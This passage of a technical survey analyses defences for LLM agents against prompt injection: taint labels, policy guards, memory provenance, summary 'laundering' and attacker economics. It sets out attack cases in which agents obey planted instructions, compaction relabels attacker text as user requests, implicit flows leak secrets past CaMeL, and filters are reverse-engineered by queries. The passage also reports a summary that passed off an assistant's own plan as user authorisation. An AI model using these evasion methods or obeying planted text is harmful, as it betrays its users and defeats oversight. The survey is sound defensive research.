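When the agent fetches the supplier's page, FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model calls the second model to summarise the text, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable, also labelled untrusted. The planning model then calls the mail tool with the colleague's address from the user's request and the second variable's name as the body. FIDES inserts the summary just before the email goes out.

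The call and the recipient are now trusted, and only the body is untrusted. A policy can allow this combination, and the planted line can't add a recipient because the planner never read it. The second model did read that line, though, and may obey an instruction to write a false or empty summary. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted body where this matters, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of web pages.

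Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their own count, which corrected some of the benchmark's verdicts, a standard attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off, and never with them on. But they labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come from a mislabelled field. In a real deployment, nobody knows in advance which fields attacks will use. They also didn't count attacks whose goal the policy allowed, such as posting a Slack message that contained no links or confidential data.

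An ordinary agent with the same kind of labels and policies also stopped every attack. Hiding the text mainly increased the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, labels and policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, labels and policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

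Averaged over the four groups, labels and policies cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84 to 42 per cent. FIDES reached 50 per cent. Travel was the only group where it did worse than the ordinary agent with labels and policies. The travel policies let many tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, so the labels rarely blocked the agent, but GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly.

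A better model reduces that kind of loss. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 points. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But no model can complete a task that the policy forbids. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment by design.

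CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, takes the separation further. Its planning model writes a program from the user's request, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags at every tool call. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens.

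Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, report a much larger drop in completed tasks on banking alone, where CaMeL's policy checks halved the completion rate. Banking tasks are especially hard for this design. Costa and colleagues classify 44 per cent of them as requiring the agent to read data before it can decide what to do, compared with 5 per cent of office tasks.

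### Label creep and tired users

When an agent reads untrusted text directly, anything in its history could influence its next tool call, so one untrusted message taints every later step (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *RTBAS*). This problem, called label creep, probably accounts for many of the 106 false alarms that FIDES raised on TaintBench.

Microsoft gives the example of an agent that reads bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The agent has a tool for changing files so that it can correct obvious typos, but the tool can't run without permission once the agent has read anything untrusted, including a public bug report. So after reading a report of a typo, the agent needs permission to correct it. The rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the report from the context.

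A guard can ask the user instead of blocking the call. In Microsoft's approval mode, the user sees the name of the tool and the label that caused the alarm, and can override the policy. Microsoft describes these approvals as coarse. The user would see that untrusted content is in the context and that the agent wants to change a file, whether the change fixes a typo or carries out an attack.

Frequent confirmation prompts also wear users down. OpenAI made users of its custom GPTs confirm every tool call, and Zhong and colleagues argue that this leads people to approve harmful requests without thinking or to abandon the product. They don't measure how often this happens. Their system, RTBAS, runs a call automatically if the labels satisfy the policy and otherwise asks the user.

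Some of these questions are unavoidable. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the user asks an agent to look up recipes for Lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from a web page, so it is untrusted even if the page is harmless, and a label can't settle whether the user wants a listed ingredient such as desiccated coconut.

### Deciding which inputs mattered

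RTBAS also reduces the number of prompts by hiding from the model the parts of the history that the next step doesn't need, so their labels no longer count. To decide which parts are needed, it uses either a language model as a judge or a small trained network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

Hiding the text is safer than dropping its label. If RTBAS hides the supplier's page before the model writes the mail call, the page can't directly influence that call, even if RTBAS misclassified it as irrelevant. The likely harm is that the model lacks a fact it needs. But the judge has to read the page to assess it, so an attacker can write the page to mislead the judge. If the page caused the judge to mark a trusted warning elsewhere in the history as irrelevant, RTBAS would hide the warning and the model would act without it. The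 call would count as trusted, even though untrusted text had determined what the model saw.

Deciding by influence therefore brings back errors that the label rule avoids. Zhong and colleagues measured attention scores for 3,424 pairs of an input and a tool call. When the call didn't depend on the input, between 74 and 86 per cent of the scores were below 0.2. When it did, 14 per cent were below 0.2 for GPT-4o and 44 per cent for Claude, so a cut-off at 0.2 would miss those dependencies. The trained network can do better than a fixed cut-off, but the overlap shows that influence is hard to infer from these scores.

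Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS prevented every AgentDojo attack that violated the security policies and lost about 2 per cent of completed tasks. However, the benchmark's attacks were not written to mislead the judge.

In earlier work, Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a small subset of the inputs that would produce a similar output, then regenerated the output from that subset. This method tests influence directly, but Zhong and colleagues estimate that with four to six levels of labels, it takes 16 to 64 extra model calls. Costa and colleagues left such methods out of FIDES for simplicity and kept the conservative rule.

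A system that labels data by origin may still have to judge content at the sink, where the data leaves. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which protects private records from people who talk to a user's agent. It labels the records by origin, and a check outside the agent's model examines everything the agent writes or shares. Not every text derived from a private record reveals it, so a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records before releasing it. That model never receives the attacker's conversation, and the agent can't skip the check.

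FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0 and 3.3 per cent of the protected items. It completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. But its final comparison depends on meaning, so a paraphrase that is indirect enough might still get past it. Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection and rely on other defences to stop it.

### Influence that leaves no labelled text

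FIDES can label the calls that the planner makes, but not the ones it omits. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES prevents explicit flows of confidential data, but they don't claim the same for control influence. Someone who sees which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still learn something about the data. Preventing this too would require forbidding nearly every public action after the agent had read anything secret, which they consider too restrictive.

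Labels can also miss data that influences which actions the agent takes. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the planner but showed the amounts, which it treated as trusted. The planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading any description. Costa and colleagues note that this broke no policy. But anyone who can send the user money can choose the amount, so an outsider could trigger the password change without writing any text. Trusting the amounts was correct for the benchmark, where no attack used that field, but would be wrong for many real accounts.

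Some tasks require untrusted text to have a small influence on what the agent does. If the user wants the email sent only when the supplier has raised its prices, the page has to affect the decision. FIDES lets the planner ask the second model a yes-or-no question and records in the label that the answer is a single bit. A choice among m options carries at most log₂ m bits. The policy can let such answers influence actions that longer untrusted text may not.

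A one-bit answer can't hold a new instruction, but the attacker may still control it. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, so a careful policy would limit the number of questions as well as the type of answer. Costa and colleagues didn't use these restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so those results don't show how well restricting answers works.

Garby and colleagues found a way for control influence to escape CaMeL's labels altogether. In their example, a program has two variables, tmp and rich, which both start out true and public. If the user's secret bank balance is above a threshold, the program sets tmp to false. If tmp is still true, it then sets rich to false. Finally, if rich is true, it sends an email.

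When the balance is high, the first step makes tmp false and labels it secret. The second assignment doesn't run, so rich stays true and public. CaMeL then allows the email, so the recipient learns that the balance is high. When the balance is low, rich becomes false and no email goes out. The value of rich depends on the secret in both cases, but CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment runs. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s, and Denning's one-line program from the first section shows its simplest form.

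The code around the tracker can also leak secrets. CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't carry labels. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each run can reveal at most one bit of it. But the loop can run the program repeatedly, so an attacker could extract the whole secret bit by bit. Garby and colleagues conclude that a guarantee holds only for the parts of the system that the tracking covers.

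The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every step of computation passes it on. An agent can copy a conversation, read untrusted text in the copy and then discard the copy, but the result keeps its label. A program can raise the trust of a value only through an explicit command, which a reviewer can look for.

Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for every program in the language, including programs a model writes while the agent is running. Noninterference means, roughly, that changing the untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of the trusted results. The theorem doesn't cover what someone can learn from whether a program finishes. They checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, and the interpreter they verified is the one that calls the model.

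On the banking tasks, an agent written in the calculus completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. This needn't contradict the theorem, which covers only how information flows, so an action the policy allows can still be harmful.

Even a perfect tracker can lose track of information that leaves the agent and comes back. A user might give an airline a passport number in one task, and the airline's tool might return it in another. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) built GAAP, described in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, to handle such cases. It logs all private data the agent has disclosed, so it can recognise that an airline's reply may contain the passport number. It also labels values derived from private data, so if "born on 1 January 2000" is reworded as an age, GAAP still treats the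 age as private.

In GAAP, the user decides which outside party may receive which kind of data, and the system stores the answer to avoid repeated questions. It doesn't rely on a trusted model or on labels that separate trusted from untrusted text. Stanley and colleagues report that it blocked every disclosure attack they tried, including some that succeeded against other systems, without greatly reducing the number of completed tasks. But GAAP protects only confidentiality. It could stop a planted instruction from making the agent send private files to a stranger, but not from making it buy the wrong product.

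Secrets can also leak through what an agent doesn't delete. Shim and colleagues describe an agent asked to clean up a list that mixes true and invented personal details. The entries it refuses to delete reveal which details are true, even though it hasn't written anything private. With PrivacyChecker, a defence that has a model look for privacy violations, 34.7 per cent of the protected items leaked this way in a live test. FlowSeal reduced this to zero.

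### Restricting actions without labels

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments instead of tracking taint, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For the supplier's page, the rules might let the agent read that page and send email only to the named colleague. Progent would then block an email to any other address, or to the whole address book, however the attacker phrased the request. But if the rule allows any text in the body, Progent won't detect that the body contains something from a private file.

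A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads any untrusted text. The rules may have to change during the task. For example, if the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, the tools it needs depend on what is in the list. The model that proposes the change also reads the list, so an instruction planted there could lead it to allow more than the task requires.

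Progent therefore compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new rules take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks whether a change would allow any new call. If it would, the change needs approval. The solver compares sets of allowed calls rather than texts, so rewording can't disguise an expansion as a restriction. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval.

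Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another benchmark for agents. Shi and colleagues report little or no loss in completed tasks. In these tests, Progent approved every expansion of permissions automatically, to simulate a careless user. The low rates therefore come from the rules the language model wrote, not from the guarantee that permissions grow only with approval. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone had already cut the rate to 2.5 per cent.

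With manual approval, no attack succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed a user who never allows unrestricted money transfers and always rejects a malicious address, so the result doesn't show what a tired user would do. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

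*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related objection that Progent's guarantee depends on its rules, which are easy to get wrong. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. If the user asks for a hotel booking and a planted review steers the agent towards a particular hotel, booking that hotel is still an allowed call. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks of this kind.

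Almost all of these results come from attacks that existed before the defence, as did the original results for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. An adaptive attacker can't remove a label by rewording the page, but can look for a harmful action that the policy allows, or attack a model that helps write the policy or judge the text. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the model that updates Progent's rules, again with automatic approval, and these raised the attack success rate only slightly.

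In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reported an independent test of Progent on AgentDojo, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. Progent reduced the average attack success rate over three runs from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time.

That second figure is lower than the first, so the adaptive attack was no stronger than the standard one. The researchers describe the test as one small data point on a weak model, with a single handwritten attack template and no automatic search for better wording. They think the result fits the idea that fixed rules on actions are harder to defeat than detectors, but doesn't prove it.

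## Where do labels get lost when text is summarised or stored?

A label only works while it stays with the text. Long-running agents summarise earlier conversation to save space, and many also keep notes for later sessions. Laundering happens when a note keeps content from a web page but loses the label showing that it came from there. Every later check then treats that content as trusted.

### What a rewrite can remove

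Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, define laundering formally. Let T(t) be the set of taints on a text t, and let φ be a rewrite such as a summary, paraphrase or translation. Laundering occurs when

T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t),

so the new text has only some of the original's taints, or none, although it keeps the meaning. The formula expresses only the loss of taints. Someone still has to judge whether the meaning survived, because a rewrite that really removes the sensitive part should lose the taint.

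In one example, a research department works on a secret project called Titan, and another department's agent writes to customers. A log entry, "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication", is reworded as "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then as "Improved login security". If the tracker relies on keywords, the first version has a confidentiality taint, but the last may have none.

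The harm in this example is debatable. The last sentence no longer reveals the codename, so a human reviewer might well let the company send it. Laundering is more dangerous with planted instructions, which can work just as well after rewording.

Wu and Gong attach taints to the record of where a text came from. Each message between agents carries a signed token that identifies the source and lists its labels and the restrictions on its use. The taints follow the label rule from the previous section, so rewording can't remove them.

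On their benchmark of 200 scenarios, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.95 with the tokens and 0.53 without them. But 160 of the scenarios were violations, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 0.89. The drop without the tokens is therefore more informative than the high score with them.

### Links between memories

Suppose the agent reads the supplier's page on Monday and saves a summary. On Thursday, another task retrieves the summary but not the page. A digital signature on the summary would show that the agent wrote it, but not what the agent had read.

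*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore combines signatures with a graph of what each memory was derived from. Like NeuroTaint, it follows flows across sessions, but it also signs each entry together with its trust label, so altering the label invalidates the signature. When the agent saves an entry, MemLineage links it to the texts that were in the model's context. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how strongly the earlier text influenced the new entry.

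Trust levels run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for text from outside. A new entry c gets the highest, and so least trusted, level among the earlier texts p whose links exceed a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }.

If no link exceeds the threshold, the entry counts as trusted. Before a sensitive action such as sending money, a gate checks the levels of the memories that support that action.

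Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label reaches the end of a chain if every link is stronger than the threshold τ, because each such link passes the label to the next entry. The guarantee doesn't hold if even one link is too weak.

In its simplest setting, MemLineage gives every text in the context a weight of 1, which amounts to the conservative label rule at any threshold below 1. To reduce the label creep this causes, it can have a language model score each text's influence, but the label then depends on the model detecting that influence after the rewrite.

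### A threshold that fails at the fifth rewrite

Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that becomes less confident with each rewrite. The weight of the link at rewrite K was

w = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1).

| Rewrite | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Label passed on at τ = 0.3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four rewrites, the last of them narrowly. At the fifth, the weight falls below the threshold and the entry counts as trusted. A higher threshold loses the label sooner. At 0.5, it is lost at the third rewrite. A developer who tested a single rewrite might conclude that any threshold below 0.9 was safe, but keeping the label through five rewrites requires a threshold below about 0.216.

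Ouyang and Hou assumed the decline in confidence and scripted it, rather than measuring it on a real judge. The judge compares each entry with the one it came from, so its confidence needn't fall at every step. The fifth summary may resemble the fourth as closely as the second resembles the first. Long chains are still riskier, because one low score is enough to lose the label. If each link independently had a 95 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, a chain of five links would keep its label about 77 per cent of the time.

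A label can also be lost without a long chain. The agent may save an entry without recording the untrusted text it came from, or the entry may be linked weakly to the untrusted text and strongly to trusted texts in the same context. In a test with a threshold of 0.3, an entry kept its label when its link to the untrusted text was 0.5 and lost it when the link was 0.2.

A stricter setting closed all three gaps in the tests. It refuses any sensitive action that rests on a memory with no recorded origin, passes the label through any link with a positive weight, and lowers the threshold for summaries of summaries. The first rule also blocked a harmless task in which the user had stored an instruction to send an email. The instruction came directly from the user, so it had no earlier text to link to. The user would have to confirm it again or connect it to a trusted entry. The other three harmless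 tasks still worked.

In scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of memory attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. Because the tests were scripted, they show that the mechanism works as designed but do not measure how often real attacks would succeed. Ouyang and Hou also tested live models, which summarised an outside document in one session and retrieved the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the unwanted action in five of 20 trials. With MemLineage, the action went through in none of 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent.

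MemLineage can also apply its labels to single arguments, which limits label creep. When the context held both trusted and untrusted text, a guard that tainted the whole context blocked all 13 sensitive actions tested. MemLineage completed nine of them without using any of the attacker's values, sometimes by replacing an attacker's value with one from a trusted source, such as a bill.

### Loss inside a trusted component

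A label can also disappear in a tool that the guard trusts. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested this on a memory that stores how probable each value of a fact is, such as which database a project uses. Every report has a reliability r, which can't exceed the trust rating of the channel it arrived through. If the fact has two possible values, each report multiplies the odds of the value it supports by

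r / (1 − r).

A report from a web page rated 0.2 multiplies the odds that its claim is true by 0.25, so repeating a false claim makes it less credible. In a simulation, 50 false reports through such a channel never overturned a belief based on four trusted ones.

When the same false claims came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data, they received the tool's high rating, and the attack success rate returned to 100 per cent. Rating the claims by their original source instead brought the rate back to 0. Singh assigned the ratings by hand and left source tracking to future work. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct label helps, but not how to preserve one in a real system.

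Wording is a poor substitute for the missing label. Singh's program also estimated reliability from how a claim was phrased, and it gave confidently worded false claims an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. A summary that left out a "maybe" could therefore raise the estimate. But relying on the source can also reduce accuracy. When true corrections arrived through a channel rated 0.3, the memory gave them too little weight, and its accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent on average.

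### Notes that turn a page into user history

Many agents use a language model to condense what they have seen into short notes. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, found that these notes often misstate where their content came from. In the paper's example, a web page recommends resuming a workflow, and the note describes it as the user's workflow. The note contains no attack phrase, but in a later task the agent may treat the workflow as something the user wanted.

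The tests used six open models with up to 14 billion parameters and a prompt with no instruction to keep track of sources. In attack scenarios based on AgentDojo, the models presented outside content as user history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation in 95.8 to 100 per cent of their notes. The agent didn't always act on such a note. When the largest model wrote the notes, 49 per cent of these attacks succeeded.

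A prompt filter made no difference in these tests, presumably because the notes no longer contained the wording it looked for. Filtering the finished notes by origin also failed, because summarising had already removed the information the filter needed.

Xu and colleagues instead record the origin before the model writes the note, in fields the model can't change. A claim in the note gets no more authority than its least trusted source. If a trusted tool reads outside data, its output also counts as outside data, which prevents the kind of laundering that Singh simulated. Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects require a recorded confirmation from the user.

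No unauthorised high-risk action got past this system in the tests. This follows almost directly from the design, because the system required a recorded confirmation and the attacks had none. The result also depends on the platform labelling sources, confirmations and risks correctly.

### Summaries in the user's place

Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex summarise a conversation when it nears the limit of what the model can read, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the two products. Every time, the product put the summary back into the conversation as a user message.

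This undermines guards such as Progent, which derives an agent's permissions from the user's request. Fei and colleagues had Progent write new rules for each request, because the agent completed a second task in 41 of 60 sessions that way, but in only seven when the rules were fixed at the start. In one example, a user asks about spending in March, and a planted transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the transfer. The summary then lists the transfer as unfinished work, and Progent treats the summary as the user's request and writes a rule that allows it.

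The same summaries were added to the conversation either as user messages or as tool results, to separate the effect of the label from that of the wording. Progent named the attacker's account in its rules in 16 of 30 cases when the summaries were user messages, and in none of 28 when they were tool results. The text was identical, so the difference came from who appeared to have written it.

Misattribution can happen without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report that a summary had presented the assistant's own plan as the user's authorisation.

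Better summaries help with some attacks. When GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, 219 of the 220 that kept the attacker's details from a planted instruction also marked them as suspicious. But when the attacker planted only data, such as an account number in a landlord's notice, these models mostly copied it without a warning. In one test, the notice gave a different account from the one the user had already provided for the landlord, and the user asked the agent to pay the rent after compaction. Rules based on the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases, while rules based on the user's own messages never allowed it.

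Fei and colleagues prove that this problem affects any guard that sees text without knowing who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the guard accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between what the guard reads in the two cases, the same measure that limits detectors of AI text. If the attacker's notice looks exactly like a real one, TV is 0 and the guard must accept both equally often. A better summariser or a stricter prompt can't change that.

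The repair lets the agent keep reading the summary but gives the guard, Progent, only the user's own messages, copied word for word and authenticated with a cryptographic tag when they arrive. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 attacked runs without the repair, seven of the attacker's actions and nine of the user's tasks succeeded. With the repair and the summary delivered as a tool result, no attacker action succeeded and the agent completed 19 tasks. It completed 27 when nothing was summarised, so summarising still made the agent less useful.

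OpenAI made a related change on 15 October 2026, when Codex's reviewer, which checks actions with side effects, began to attribute summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues built their own version of such a filter and found that it worked as well as their tags inside a single process. It failed when the conversation passed through a file the agent could edit, because an attacker could then replay old messages. The tags prevent such replays as long as the agent can't reach the keys.

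### Coding agents that flatten the conversation

Some agents lose the label before the model writes the summary. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested the summarising step of nine coding agents. Five first flatten the conversation into one block of plain text, so only the text itself indicates who spoke. In 87 to 100 per cent of trials with these five, content an attacker had placed in a file or web page appeared in the summary as an instruction from the user.

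The other four keep each message's role, such as user or tool, in a separate typed field, and the same attack never worked on them. The planted text often reached their summaries too, but it was attributed to a document. The difference between the two groups was therefore whether the code recorded where the text came from.

Most of these tests ran the agents' real summarising prompts on constructed conversations, so the percentages apply to the summarising step, not to complete attacks. When Dabirsiaghi filled the context window, as happens before a real compaction, the agent carried out the attacker's command in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of runs.

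Codex is one of the four agents with a rate of 0, although Fei and colleagues found that it inserted its summaries as user messages. These results are compatible because an agent has to preserve the origin of text both when it passes the conversation to the summariser and when it inserts the summary. Codex kept the speakers apart in the first step but gave the summary the wrong role in the second.

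The simplest fix is to record who said what in a separate field at every stage. An agent that flattens its conversations into plain text can also check the summary afterwards, because the program still has the user's original messages in memory. Dabirsiaghi wrote code that compares every statement attributed to the user with those messages and relabels any it can't match. It caught 77 per cent of the laundered text and wrongly relabelled 2 per cent of the legitimate content. Telling the summariser to ignore injected instructions stopped only 13 to 25 per cent.

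### Which losses have a simple repair?

In the coding agents, the program had information about who wrote each message but discarded it. Developers can fix this with ordinary code that stores the origin separately and copies it to everything derived from the message.

The keyword tracker in the Titan example and the judge in MemLineage lose labels for a different reason. Both infer a text's origin or influence from its content, and rewording can hide the evidence for that inference. A better judge would make fewer mistakes, but no simple code change would eliminate them.

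Even a label kept in a separate field becomes less precise when a model combines several sources. A summary of the user's messages and a web page must carry the page's label, so the user's own instructions in it are also treated as untrusted. Xu and colleagues avoid this by labelling individual claims, but then the system has to decide which source each claim came from. Their system matches file names, web addresses, account details and other specific values, and uses the least trusted source if several match. This works well for values that must be copied exactly, but less well for a paraphrased request.

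Fei and colleagues avoid the problem for the user's messages by keeping an exact copy outside the summary, but this protects only what the user said. If the user asks the agent to pay whichever account the landlord's notice gives, the account number has to come from the notice. The guard then needs proof that the landlord sent the notice, such as a signature on the document or on the output of the tool that fetched it.

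## What does evasion cost the attacker?

An evadable guard may still be worth having if getting past it costs more than the attack would earn. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) proposed comparing the cost of circumventing a mechanism, its work factor, with a potential attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password. Its 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities may be enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords per second gets through them all in under half a second.

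They also warned that the work factor is often impossible to calculate. Some mechanisms can't be defeated by systematic search, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or look for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes. This warning applies more to the taint tracker than to the pattern detector. An attacker can try one rewording after another on a pattern detector, and an observer can count the attempts. Rewording doesn't change a label that the tracker carries with the data, so the attacker has to find a mislabelled source or a careless policy instead.

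### Two attackers and one guard

Suppose an attacker spends F on preparation and c on each attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. An attack on a goal worth V then pays if

V > F + c/p.

A mass attacker spreads the preparation cost F over many victims, while a targeted attacker has to recover it from one. For example, a mass attacker might spend $1,000 on preparation, send a planted text to a million agents at one cent each, and earn $2 per success. If 5 per cent of attempts succeed, the attacker earns $100,000 and keeps $89,000 after costs. If a guard cuts the success rate to 0.1 per cent, the attacker earns only $2,000 and loses $9,000 overall.

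A targeted attacker might spend $5,000 studying one company and $5 on each attempt to obtain a payment of $50,000. At a success rate of 5 per cent, the expected cost of one success is $5,100. The same guard cuts the success rate by a factor of 50, which raises the expected cost to $10,000 and leaves a profit of $40,000. All these numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Such a guard makes a thin-margin attack unprofitable but hardly affects a wide-margin one.

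Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, used similar reasoning to explain why so few internet users become victims each year even though billions neglect basic precautions. Scalable attacks cost almost the same however many users they reach. Targeted attacks take effort for each user, so a targeted attacker needs victims who are visibly worth far more than average. In *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, Herley added that criminals who work for money must profit on average, so many technically possible attacks never happen. An agent that can pay a company's invoices is visible and valuable enough to justify the effort of a targeted attack.

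Scale can also help the attacker. Suppose the mass attacker pays another $5,000 for a phrasing that restores the 5 per cent success rate. If all million agents use the same guard, the phrasing restores that rate across all of them, and the profit returns to $84,000. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley on attacks whose rewards grow faster than their costs: "you attack everyone as often as possible." A guard deters mass attackers for long only if a bypass found at one target doesn't work on the others, or if the defender blocks the bypass before the attacker earns back its cost.

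### The price of a paraphrase

Rewording is the cheapest part of the work. Suppose a language model costs $2 for every million tokens it reads and $10 for every million it writes. Turning a 500-token instruction into another 500 tokens then costs

500 × $2/1,000,000 + 500 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.006.

A thousand versions cost $6. A model ten times as expensive would still charge only six cents per version.

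Testing a paraphrase costs more than generating it, because the attacker has to run an agent on it. If the agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000 during a task, a test costs 12 cents at the same prices, or twenty times as much as the paraphrase. The attacker pays for these tests, but in the real attack, whoever runs the agent that reads the planted page pays for its tokens.

A reworded instruction also has to keep working. The attacker's success rate, p, is the probability that a text gets past the guard multiplied by the probability that the model then obeys it. If a stock phrase gets past 2 per cent of the time and the model then obeys it 30 per cent of the time, p is 0.6 per cent. A vague hint might get past 90 per cent of the time, but if the model then obeys it only 1 per cent of the time, p is 0.9 per cent. The attacker gains only 0.3 percentage points, even though the guard now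 stops just one text in ten.

How much a disguise weakens an attack depends on the model being attacked. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its defences don't improve with it. The attacker and the model may communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. A more capable model can also follow a more distant paraphrase, so upgrading the agent's model may make evasion easier if the guard stays the same. In the institute's data from a public competition, however, capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness between models.

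In its 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports a direct measurement of how much a jailbreak reduces a model's capability. OpenAI had run an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work for many forbidden requests without changes. It tested the best one found on a set of cybersecurity tasks with blocking switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. The jailbreak was in a user's prompt, not in a page the agent had read, so a planted instruction may reduce capability more.

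Reuse matters even more in attacks with many steps. OpenAI argues that serious cyber attacks with an agent take dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort rises exponentially if the attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each turn. If each step has an even chance of getting through, all ten steps of a ten-step attack get through about once in a thousand tries. OpenAI concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks because an attacker can reuse one on every turn and avoid this problem.

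### Learning the rules

An attacker can learn the rules in a published pattern list just by reading it. Saltzer and Schroeder still recommended open designs, because they thought security should depend on a key or password, which is easier to protect than a secret mechanism. A pattern list has no key, so anyone who knows the list knows what it misses. Publishing how a label-based tracker works is less risky, because knowing how labels combine doesn't help anyone remove one. The published policy may still reveal which harmful actions it allows.

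An attacker who can't read a firewall's rules may still see which inputs it blocks. *Another Brick Off the Wall* (Argyros and Stais, 2016) presents research with two colleagues on how many queries it takes to reconstruct a web firewall's filter from those results alone. They used 15 filters from ModSecurity and PHPIDS, all written as regular expressions. Their program models a filter as a set of states with rules for moving between them, tests whether the filter accepts particular strings, and corrects the model after a wrong prediction. It also groups characters that the filter treats alike, which cut queries about fifteenfold on average compared with an older method.

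Learning one filter took between 118 and 433,177 queries of this kind, with a median of 37,020. A remote attacker would need more queries, because the experiment confirmed each model by comparing it with the real filter.

But attackers don't need a complete model. In a variant of the method, the program also received a grammar, a set of rules for generating attack strings. It repeatedly sent the filter an attack string that its current model predicted would pass. If the string passed, the program had found a way in, and if the filter blocked it, the program used the result to correct its model. When the grammar contained no string that could pass, the program stopped after 81 to 113,714 queries, with a median of 8,103, and had recovered about 90 per cent of the filter's states on average. The researchers found more than ten previously unknown weaknesses in popular firewalls this way.

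Pattern detectors for agents use the same kind of regular expression, so the method should work on them too. No grammar generates every English sentence that a model will follow, but an attacker can use a language model to generate rewordings instead.

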